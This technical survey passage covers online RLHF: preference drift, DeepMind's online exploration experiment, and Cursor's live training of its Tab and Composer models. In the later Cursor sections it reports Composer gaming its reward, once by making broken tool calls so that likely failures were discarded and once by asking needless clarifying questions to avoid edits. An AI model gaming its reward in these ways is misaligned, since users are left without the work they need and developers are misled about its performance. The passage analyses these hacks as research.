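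Liu and colleagues also consider people who remember the past and rank options by their average utility so far. This average can change by at most 2/t in round t, however much the utilities jump. If people rank all the options and τ is constant, the learner needs no limit on P. If they rank only those shown, the proof requires P to grow more slowly than T^(1/3), though in simulations the regret was still sublinear when P grew as T^0.7. Very consistent rankings again make sublinear regret impossible. The slowly changing average helps the learner, but it also makes the feedback lag behind changes in utility. A person who judges a model on 10,000 past answers will be slow to report that its recent ones have stopped being useful.

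These results compare the learner with the best single option in hindsight, which is a weak test of adaptation. If A is better by 1 in the first half of the rounds and B is better by 1 in the second, a learner that always chooses A has zero regret.

The model-routing experiment also tests convergence more than adaptation. Liu and colleagues imagine a service that sends each prompt to some of four models, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and asks the user to rank the answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A reward model scored the answers in place of users, and the simulation based its rankings on average utility. The router's average regret fell over time for different temperatures and numbers of answers. But the dataset was fixed, so there was no lasting shift to detect, and the router chose among four finished models without updating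 any of them.

### New preferences or new users

The two-world example doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because the rounds could be visits by different people, some with a mild preference for A and others with a strong preference for B. Pooled data from a real service can have the same problem. Suppose programmers prefer brief answers 90% of the time and students 20%. If programmers make 70% of the comparisons, the overall rate is 69%. If students later make 70% of them, the rate falls to 41%, although neither group's preferences have changed.

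Discounting is the wrong response to this change. It would move the service towards long answers for everyone, including the programmers, and the system would have to relearn the programmers' preference when they came back in larger numbers. A reward that takes the type of user as part of the prompt does not drift in this case, and old comparisons remain as useful as new ones. Developers can tell the two situations apart by comparing win rates within each group over time, using the same pairs of responses. The pairs have to stay the same because a retrained policy produces new responses, which change the win rates even when the users have not changed.

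*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) builds this distinction into a system that summarises product reviews. Each user has a separate list of weights, adding up to 1, for aspects such as durability and ease of use. The system measures a user's drift as the sum of the absolute changes in these weights between rounds. If one user's weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 and another's stay at 0.3 and 0.7, both have zero drift, but a system that pooled them would measure a change of 0.8 each time one user followed the other.

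PREFER learns from a score for each summary rather than from comparisons between summaries, and it subtracts a baseline calculated from past scores. It updates only the user's weights and the choice of review sentences, not the language model. In a human study, summaries written for a particular shopper's situation beat generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, which supports the idea that needs differ between people and situations. The tests of adaptation over time used simulated feedback, so they do not show how quickly real users' preferences change.

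Separate estimates also need enough data from each user. A user who makes one comparison a day takes more than three months to fill a window of 100, and even then the standard error is about 5 points. Developers can pool similar users to get estimates sooner, but a change in the mix of users within a group can again look like a change in their preferences.

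## Google DeepMind's online RLHF experiment

The one-pass method reduces the computation per update by changing only the last layer of a reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated a reward model and a nine-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. Their best learner also chose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 comparisons.

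### Four learners

The policy started as a fine-tuned version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. About 200,000 training prompts arrived in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. A simulator made the comparisons. It was a reward model that the researchers had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human comparisons. To evaluate a policy, they measured how often the simulator preferred the policy's responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

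| Learner | Responses it submits | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | One reward model and one policy, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest period's policy | From the starting weights every 400 batches, on all choices so far |
| Online | Two from the current policy | A small adjustment after every batch |
| Online, information-directed | The pair with the most uncertain outcome among 16 from the current policy | As above, with extra networks that estimate uncertainty |

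The periodic learner's first period lasts 25,600 choices. Until then it compares only the starting policy's responses, as the offline learner does, so results at 20,000 choices do not test periodic retraining. By 20,000 choices, the two online learners have updated their policies after each of more than 300 batches.

### The policy update

After each batch, the online learner fits its reward model to the 64 new choices. The reward model then supplies the signal for the policy. For a pair of responses y and y′, it predicts the probability p that the judge prefers y, and the learner moves the policy's weights in the direction

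(p − 1/2 + c) · ∇log π(y|x) − β∇D.

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest, and c is a small positive constant. D is the KL divergence between the policy and an anchor whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. Without c and the anchor, this is a form of REINFORCE, a method from 1992.

If the predicted probability p that y beats y′ is 0.8, the signal for y is p − 1/2 = 0.3, and the learner raises the probability of y. The predicted probability that y′ wins is 0.2, so its signal is −0.3, and the learner lowers the probability of y′. Adding an illustrative c of 0.05 to both signals changes them to 0.35 and −0.25, so the learner encourages the better response more strongly than it discourages the worse one. If the two responses are equally good, both signals are 0.05.

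The learner could instead use the judge's choices directly, with +0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser. The average signal for y would still be 0.3, but the signal from a single choice would have the wrong sign one time in five. The reward model's prediction is less noisy because it draws on all earlier comparisons, but any errors in the reward model are passed on to the policy.

A reward model also lets the learner train on responses that the judge has not compared. After a first policy step, the online learner samples 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and ranks them by estimated reward. It pairs the highest with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, and uses each pair in both orders. This second step trains the policy on 256 responses without any new choices from the judge.

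### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues describe a common failure in RLHF that they call "tanking", in which the policy improves for a while and then gets much worse. To benefit from online learning, they first had to prevent tanking, which they did by adding the constant c, which they call an "affirmative nudge". They introduced it as a practical remedy, and the theory that may explain it comes from other papers.

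The constant c makes the selected responses more likely at the expense of the others, because the learner trains on the extremes of 16 samples rather than a random sample. If the policy learned from a random sample of its own responses, the constant would have no average effect. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero over those responses, and the average stays zero when multiplied by c.

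*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a 2025 paper, explains how training on another policy's responses can go wrong. Training can raise the log-probability of a good response only until its probability reaches one, but it can lower that of a bad response indefinitely. Going from 1% to 0.01% changes the log-probability as much as going from 0.01% to 0.0001%. A policy that learns from its own fresh samples soon stops producing the bad response and so stops training on it. With old samples, training keeps pushing the response down and can eventually damage the whole model, since all responses depend on the same weights. The paper also argues that remedies such as a shifted baseline work by partly ignoring bad responses, which limits how much a policy can learn from old data.

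Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the signal r − V, a reward minus a baseline. Lowering V is the same as adding a positive constant to the signal. In their analysis, a learner trains to convergence on responses from a fixed sampling policy. If V is below the sampling policy's average reward, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the sampling policy and can keep a range of responses. When V reaches that average, the new policy generally collapses onto a single response, which may not be the best one.

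For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the sampling policy's average reward is 0.275. Their formula gives the following probabilities.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| After training, V = 0.275 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After training, V = 0 | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| After training, V = −10 | 49% | 46% | 5% |

With a baseline of V = 0.275, the best response disappears because it is too rare, and later rounds cannot bring it back. At V = 0, its share rises to 18%. If the new policy then becomes the sampling policy, the share rises to 31% in the next round and 47% in the one after. A very low baseline also preserves the best response, but learning is slow.

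Without the nudge, the DeepMind signal is at this tipping point. The values of p for a pair and its reverse sum to one, so p − 1/2 averages zero, just as r − V does when V equals the average reward. Adding a positive constant moves the signal to the safer side. This is a plausible explanation for the nudge, but the theorem does not cover the experiment, because the policy there generates new responses for every batch and never trains to convergence on old ones. Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering the baseline as the policy moves further from the one that produced the data, so a system with delayed feedback might need a larger nudge.

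Some experimental evidence supports shifting the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of a 0.1 shift on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method worked both when the sampling model was updated only at intervals and when it lagged behind the trained model.

In October 2026, Cao, Yuan and Xie showed in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the shift adds a small amount of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the sampling policy's responses. This pulls the policy towards responses that are common in the data and away from those whose high estimated reward rests on little evidence. With the shift, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the benchmark policy instead of every candidate policy.

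In this theorem, however, the shift shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 16 responses per prompt, it is about 0.047 for 100 prompts and 0.0047 for 10,000. A constant shift would keep pulling the policy away from the optimum. The theorem also assumes a fixed reference policy, whereas DeepMind's anchor moves.

### An anchor that follows the policy

The anchor changes after each update according to

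new anchor = ρ · old anchor + (1 − ρ) · current weights,

where ρ is slightly below one. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analysed an anchor of this kind. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction with gradient g. Near the anchor, the KL divergence is about λδ²/2, where δ is the distance from the anchor and λ is the curvature, so the penalty pulls back with a strength of βλδ.

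With a fixed reference, the policy stops where the two forces balance, at a distance of g/(βλ). A moving anchor keeps catching up, so the policy slows down but does not stop. Zhang and Ba's equations give it a steady speed per update of

αg · (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + αβλ),

where α is the step size. With ρ = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, this is half the speed without a penalty. The anchor stays 100 updates behind. After 3,200 updates, the policy is about 32 times as far from its starting point as from its anchor. If the KL divergence kept growing with the square of the distance, its divergence from the starting model would be about 1,000 times the divergence that the penalty measures.

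A moving anchor therefore limits how far the policy can move in one step or a short series of steps, but not how far it can move overall. The learner has no fixed Gibbs policy to aim for, and the regret bounds from the earlier sections do not apply. Preventing reward hacking has to depend mainly on new preference choices that correct the reward model as the policy moves.

The anchor's distance from the policy also affects how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose the anchor gives each of two responses half the time, and the policy gives one of them 99% of the time. The divergence from the policy to the anchor, the direction used with the fixed reference in earlier sections, is 0.64, and the divergence in the opposite direction is 1.61. As the policy approaches 100%, the first never exceeds 0.69, while the second grows without limit, so the second penalises a policy much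 more for abandoning a response that the anchor still gives. The direction hardly matters when the anchor is close to the policy. If the policy gives the response 51% of the time, for example, the divergence is 0.0002 in both directions.

Some RLHF methods used moving anchors before the DeepMind experiment. Zhang and Ba mention two from 2024, TR-DPO and WARP. Zhang and Ba combined a moving anchor with a better estimate of the KL divergence and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA from 29.7% to 45.8%. The model answered the HotpotQA questions with a search engine. The result does not isolate the effect of the anchor. It also does not show whether a moving anchor is safe when a learned reward model supplies the signal, because these questions have known answers.

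### Choosing the most informative pair

A single reward model can predict a 50% win rate either because people would split evenly between two responses or because it has too little data to tell which they prefer. To distinguish these cases, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small ensemble heads, each of which makes its own reward estimate from the main network's features. They call this design an epistemic neural network.

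Each head includes two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. Training brings the heads' predictions closer together on responses like those in the data. On unfamiliar responses, the fixed networks tend to keep the predictions apart, so disagreement between heads indicates a lack of data. According to the researchers, the heads increase the model's parameter count by well under 5%.

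For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Every head predicts the outcome of every pair, and the learner submits the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Three hypothetical pairs illustrate this rule.

| Pair | Predictions that the first response wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same answer | 50% from every head | 50% | 0 |
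| A good answer and a bad one | 95% from every head | 95% | 0 |
| Two answers with different content | 90% from half the heads, 10% from the rest | 50% | 0.16 |

A rule that chose the pair whose average prediction was nearest to 50% could not distinguish the first pair from the third. In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to label a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers produced this example with the initial reward model, before training it on any of the experiment's choices. At that stage, the variance came from random networks, so it mainly measured how different the responses were.

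Drawing 16 responses also makes rare ones easier to find. A response that the policy gives 1% of the time appears for 2% of prompts when two responses are sampled, and for 15% when 16 are. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears for only 0.16% of prompts even with 16 samples, so this method only partly solves the problem that motivated XPO.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had obtained their best results in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* with a different rule, double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions at random from the learner's uncertainty model and submits the response that scores highest under each. Either response could therefore plausibly be the best. The variance rule can choose two poor responses if it is unclear which one the judge would prefer, so it suits paid annotators better than live users.

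### The tenfold saving

Periodic and plain online training did much better than offline training, and the information-directed learner did best by a large margin. At 30 seconds per comparison, reducing 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 would save annotators 1,500 hours.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice problem about walking speed. The offline policy made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the four options was correct, while the information-directed policy found the right one. The researchers chose this example because it was simple and extreme, so it does not show how often such improvements occurred.

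The experiment does not fully isolate the benefit of choosing informative pairs. The online learner's reward model ends in a single linear layer, while the information-directed learner's main reward estimate comes from a network with two hidden layers, so part of the gain could come from a better reward model. None of the four learners combined the larger network with random pairs, and none chose the two most different responses without estimating uncertainty.

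The saving is also only in the number of choices collected. The information-directed learner generates 1,024 responses per batch to select its queries, while a learner that submits two random samples per prompt generates 128. The extra generation is worthwhile if human judgements are expensive, but less so if an AI judge can provide judgements cheaply.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper's most striking figure is that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion choices with offline training. Asghari and colleagues did not measure this. They fitted the curve

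w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of both learners, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants fitted separately for each learner. They then calculated how many offline choices would give the same win rate.

Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed learner. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The calculation also extrapolates the offline curve from 200,000 choices, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many.

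Both curves approach a win rate of 100%, which may be unrealistic. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate because the starting policy rarely produced the best responses, it might never match the online learner, however many choices it used, and the saving would then have no finite value.

A large saving in data can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. If b were 0.1 for offline training, ten times as many choices would raise a win rate of 70% only to about 76%. Raising it from 70% to 73% would take nearly three times as much data, yet 3 points is about the margin of error with 1,000 test prompts, each counted as a win or a loss. A small error in the win rate could therefore greatly change the estimated saving.

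*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, reaches a similar judgement. It describes the improvement within the simulator as solid but is more cautious about the projection, because human annotators, different prompts or stronger starting models could change the result.

### Evidence for a separate reward model

The design of Asghari and colleagues' experiment suggests several reasons why methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, did worse. A reward model combines evidence from many noisy choices, scores responses that the judge has not compared, and can include an ensemble that estimates uncertainty. DPO's implicit reward can also score new responses, but it changes with every policy update and does not indicate how much data supports it. Comparing the four main learners does not show which of these differences matters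 most.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection without a separate reward model. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and found little or no benefit over choosing pairs at random. Their selection method took about 20 times as long per cycle. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough, and that modern pretrained models need only a little guidance.

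This result does not directly contradict DeepMind's, because the two selection rules are almost opposites. Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policy predicts the outcome of these pairs most confidently, and if the members of an ensemble agreed with that prediction, their variance would be low. The experiment shows that a method called "uncertainty-based" can fail to improve on random selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one such method and left open whether larger models would behave differently.

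Active selection did help in one case, by preserving Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy when it learned from a safety reward model. Random selection reduced average accuracy by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller with the stronger models.

### One simulator as teacher and examiner

In the DeepMind experiment, the same simulator was used to supply the training choices and to calculate the final win rates, so any exploitation of its biases would count as improvement. More efficient exploration would help the learner find these biases sooner. Oh and colleagues observed an extreme version of this problem with a weak reward model as the judge. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a much stronger basis for a judge,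 but a win rate from the same simulator cannot rule out a milder form of the problem.

Learning from the simulator is also easier than learning from people would be. Its choices come from a fixed reward function, so they contain no preference cycles, do not drift, and do not differ between groups of users. The tenfold saving may not carry over to annotators who disagree with one another.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. Outside researchers cannot repeat it exactly because Google has not released the weights of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the paper leaves out details needed to reconstruct the training.

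The simulator also returned its choices immediately, so the reward model could learn from each one before the next batch. If people's judgements arrived a day late, the reward model could still learn from them, but until then the heads would keep disagreeing about the same kinds of response, and the learner would keep submitting similar pairs. This already happens on a small scale within a batch of 64, because the learner chooses all the pairs before receiving any results. With a long delay, it would need to account for the comparisons it had already requested.

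## Cursor's training on live user behaviour

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, trains two of its models, Tab and Composer, on the reactions of programmers at work. In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, a simulator judged every response immediately, and nobody needed the responses for anything. Tab suggests edits as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. The figures for both systems come from Cursor's own posts, which give no sample sizes or margins of error, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

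### Tab and the cost of an unwanted suggestion

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. It handles over 400 million requests a day, as Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). For each request, the model either shows a suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects, or shows nothing.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

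0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. This is equivalent to a penalty of 0.25 for every suggestion shown and a reward of 1 if the user accepts it. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% would raise the penalty to 0.4, which makes the rewards 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection.

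The production reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. If size had no effect, closing a bracket would receive the same reward as writing ten correct lines.

Cursor trained Tab itself to stay silent rather than training a separate filter, so the decision draws on what the model has learned about code. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small model to score each situation on 11 features and hid suggestions scoring below 15%.

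The update is a policy gradient. Training raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its reward and lowers it if the reward is negative. Suppose that in some situation the model shows a particular suggestion with probability q and is otherwise silent. The average push on the log-odds of showing it is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

If p is 40%, the push is 0.0375 when q is 50%, but only 0.0015 when q is 1%. A model that has wrongly learned to stay silent is therefore slow to correct itself, and it can't learn whether the user would have accepted a suggestion it didn't show. Heavy traffic offsets much of this slowness. A situation that arises once in a million requests occurs about 33 times in two hours, so at q = 1% the model tries the suggestion about once every six hours. Jain describes no exploration bonus, so Tab seems to try doubtful suggestions only through the randomness of its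 policy.

### What the Tab figures imply

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49, and the simplified reward would rise from 5 to 10.6.

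A model can raise its accept rate just by withholding suggestions that users are likely to reject. If the old model had withheld 21 of its 100 suggestions, and users would have rejected all 21, its accept rate would have risen by 27%. If users would have accepted 10% of them, it would have risen by 18%. So unless users would have rejected almost all the withheld suggestions, the ones the new model still shows must have improved too.

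A month later, developers of the open-source training framework RLinf imitated the method in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). They modified a code-completion plugin to report a rejection if the user made other edits or did not press Tab within ten seconds. They did not have enough users, so they had a language model score the completions instead. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The language model that scored completions during training also produced the test scores, so the result does not show that programmers would accept more of the completions.

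### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor extended the approach to Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. These can reproduce a codebase very faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids having to model that person.

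Each cycle has five steps:

1. The current version serves users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts these interactions, which contain billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. The training system computes an update to all the model's weights.
4. The developers run the updated model on a set of tests to look for regressions.
5. If they find no significant regression, they release it, and the next cycle begins.

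The whole cycle takes about five hours. In randomised comparisons with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' codebases 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These changes are small, but at Cursor's scale they are unlikely to be due to chance. If codebases had kept 80% of edits and each group had 100,000 sessions, a relative rise of 2.28% would be ten times the standard error. The measures are harder to interpret. A user who gives up on a task sends no dissatisfied follow-up, and an edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has noticed its fault. Both measures also resemble the user responses from which Cursor derives its rewards, so they are not an independent test of code quality.

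Both systems collect feedback on single responses rather than pairs, so, as the first section noted, the reward depends partly on how hard the task was. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Differences in difficulty then account for 38% of the variance in success, even if the policy never changes. In simulated training, the policy can attempt the same task several times, and comparing the results removes this noise. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Composer 2 was trained this way. The live loop has to average the noise out, and Jackson and colleagues confirm that it needs large batches to make progress.

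### Why old responses mislead the learner

According to Jain, Cursor releases new versions frequently mainly because the policy gradient is unbiased only if the responses come from the policy being updated. After an update, all the existing data come from an earlier policy, so Cursor has to release the new policy to collect data from it. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

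For example, suppose an earlier version of the model gave response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, and the current version gives each 50%. Both responses earn a reward of 1, so there is no reason to change the policy. Each B in the data contributes +0.5 to the policy gradient for B's log-odds, and each A contributes −0.5. With data from the current version, these contributions cancel on average. With data from the earlier version, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the update moves the policy back towards A only because A used to be more common. If both responses earned −1, the average would be +0.3, and the update would move the policy even further towards B.

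Importance weighting, the standard correction from the first section, removes this bias. The ratios of current to old probability are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The average becomes 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0, which is the correct value.

The correction adds noise, because a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the estimate. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each response. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of responses. In the example, it shrinks as the current policy moves away from the old one.

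| Current probability of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Effective sample size, share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 4 | 31% |
| 95% | 0.06 | 4.75 | 22% |

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If those token weights are independent and the square of each averages 1.002, the effective share is 37% for a 500-token response and 0.005% for a 5,000-token one.

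Staleness quickly makes this worse. When successive updates push in the same direction, the logarithm of the average squared weight grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. If the effective share is 90% after one update, it is about 7% after five and 0.003% after ten. If the updates go in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the share after ten is about 35%.

### How much staleness training can tolerate

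Developers often accept some staleness to save time. If generating a batch of responses takes 60 minutes and training on it takes 40, each update takes 100 minutes when the steps run in sequence. In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed asynchronous RLHF, in which the learner trains on one batch while a slightly older copy of the policy generates the next. In this example, that would cut the time per update to 60 minutes. Lambert uses their scheme to explain asynchronous training in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and identifies the main difficulties as keeping training stable and preserving a useful learning signal.

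Huang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) that later asynchronous systems ran up to three times as fast as synchronous ones. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using responses up to ten updates old and capping the importance weights at 8, the effective sample size collapsed, the policy moved sharply away from the one producing the responses, and accuracy fell. Their remedy reduces the step size in proportion to the square root of the effective share of the sample, so a fall to a quarter of the normal share halves the step. It also subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise the variance of the weighted gradient. On a task with tool use and responses up to two updates old, this method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. They also report stable training with responses up to 128 updates old.

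How much staleness is safe depends on more than the number of updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the step size and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that writes the responses. They used GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt, without special corrections for staleness. The table shows when training collapsed on mathematics problems. The results were the same for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

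| Step size | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | update 32 | update 32 | update 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | update 64 | update 64 | update 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | update 160 | update 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | update 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the step size multiplied by the interval between refreshes. All runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and all collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the step size. When a run did collapse, the timing depended only on the step size. Many of the runs that collapsed improved at first, so early progress is poor evidence that the settings are safe. Most settings had only one run, and the safe limit will differ for other models and methods.

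Other methods work better with old data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for such data matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, with fewer samples. In all these experiments, a program could check the answers, so a response's reward stayed the same however old it was. But a programmer's reaction to a suggestion may become outdated as their code and habits change.

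If each Cursor release includes a single update, as Jain's account implies for Tab, the training data can be hours old without being even one update behind the current policy. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's data as fully or almost fully on-policy. A faster cycle mainly lets Cursor make more updates per day without using responses from older policies.

Even with fresh data, reinforcement learning may work better in short bursts than continuously. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends live-streamed advertisements on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Training on candidates from an old policy gave an average reward of 0.675, against 0.864 with candidates from the current one. The reward was higher still, at 0.913, when the system alternated short bursts of reinforcement learning with longer periods of ordinary training on users' behaviour. The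 result suggests that frequent updates can disrupt what a model has already learned, although a learned model supplied part of the reward and recommending advertisements is very different from programming.

### Limiting change without a stated KL penalty

Neither of Cursor's posts on live training mentions a KL penalty. According to Cursor's technical report, Composer 2's simulated training does use one, and the developers estimate the divergence by averaging the plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. A popular alternative adds a correction that reduces noise when the models are similar but can greatly increase it when they are not. If the first model gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the second gives it 50%, one draw of that token contributes −6.2 to the plain estimate and 493 to the alternative.

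Cursor describes two controls on the live loop, short cycles and regression tests. A short cycle limits how far the policy can move before users judge its new behaviour. The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and comes with a much shorter description. The technical report also lists separate tests of code quality, instruction following, and whether the model avoids editing when the user has only asked a question.

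These controls restrict each release more than they restrict the total change. At one release every five hours, Cursor could make about 34 a week. Suppose each one lowered the success rate on a 500-task benchmark by 0.2 points. The benchmark's standard error is about 2 points, so no single comparison with the previous release would reveal the decline, but after a week the total would be nearly 7 points. Comparing each release with a fixed older version would make the decline much easier to detect. DeepMind's moving anchor has the same weakness of restricting each step more than the total change.

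### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

If success earns 1 and failure −1, for example, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, so a broken tool call earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Tab's reward deliberately lets the model avoid a negative reward by making no suggestion, which earns zero and is often what the user wants. Composer could avoid one only because of an accident in data cleaning,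 and the user still needed the task done.

This could happen without any example rewarding a broken call, because each failed attempt lowered the probability of making a valid call in similar situations and so raised the probability of the alternatives, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. The penalty also has to be large enough. In the illustration, a broken call with a penalty of 0.5 would still be worthwhile when the chance of success is below 25%. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered this hack.

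The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk in the reward function. Without a fix, the share of interactions with edits would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the change while monitoring the model and altered the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They have not published the old or the new formula.

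A regression test could easily miss this hack, because a model that edits less would score better on a test for unwanted edits. Detecting the hack requires either a second test, in which the request is clear and the model should edit, or a record of editing rates in real use, which Cursor had.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit errors anywhere in the process that turns user behaviour into rewards. But they argue that hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal an error to fix.

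The two examples support only part of this argument, because the hacks developed even though real users were present in both. In the first, Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so any annoyance they caused users had no effect on training. In the second, users' reactions alone did not stop the policy from asking more questions, and the developers discovered the problem through monitoring.

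Live use provides evidence that the reward leaves out. A simulated run may record little besides the score, while a product can also record whether users keep the code, repeat their request or return the next day. These measures can fall while the reward rises, and developers who investigate the divergence can find a hack that the model would otherwise keep exploiting. This advantage depends on tracking measures that the reward does not already include.

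It also depends on users noticing the harm. Users will complain within minutes if an agent breaks the build, but they may not complain about a security flaw it introduces for months. They also won't complain about a bad answer they approve of, a problem that also affects chat models trained on user approval. Every hack harms users until the developers fix it.

Jackson and colleagues also say, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

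### Longer tasks

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. Feedback will then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because it will concern a finished result.

This will force Cursor to choose between fresh data and better judgements. With a five-hour cycle, it can train on whether an edit survived its first hour, but not on whether the edit caused a fault the following week. If Cursor waits a week for that information while still releasing every five hours, the judgement will concern a policy about 34 releases old. Importance weighting is less reliable over such a gap, particularly for long tasks. If Cursor slows its releases to match, it will make one update a week, as Anthropic did in 2022. Cursor could instead train a reward model on the late judgements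 and use it to score recent work, but the policy might exploit the reward model's errors.

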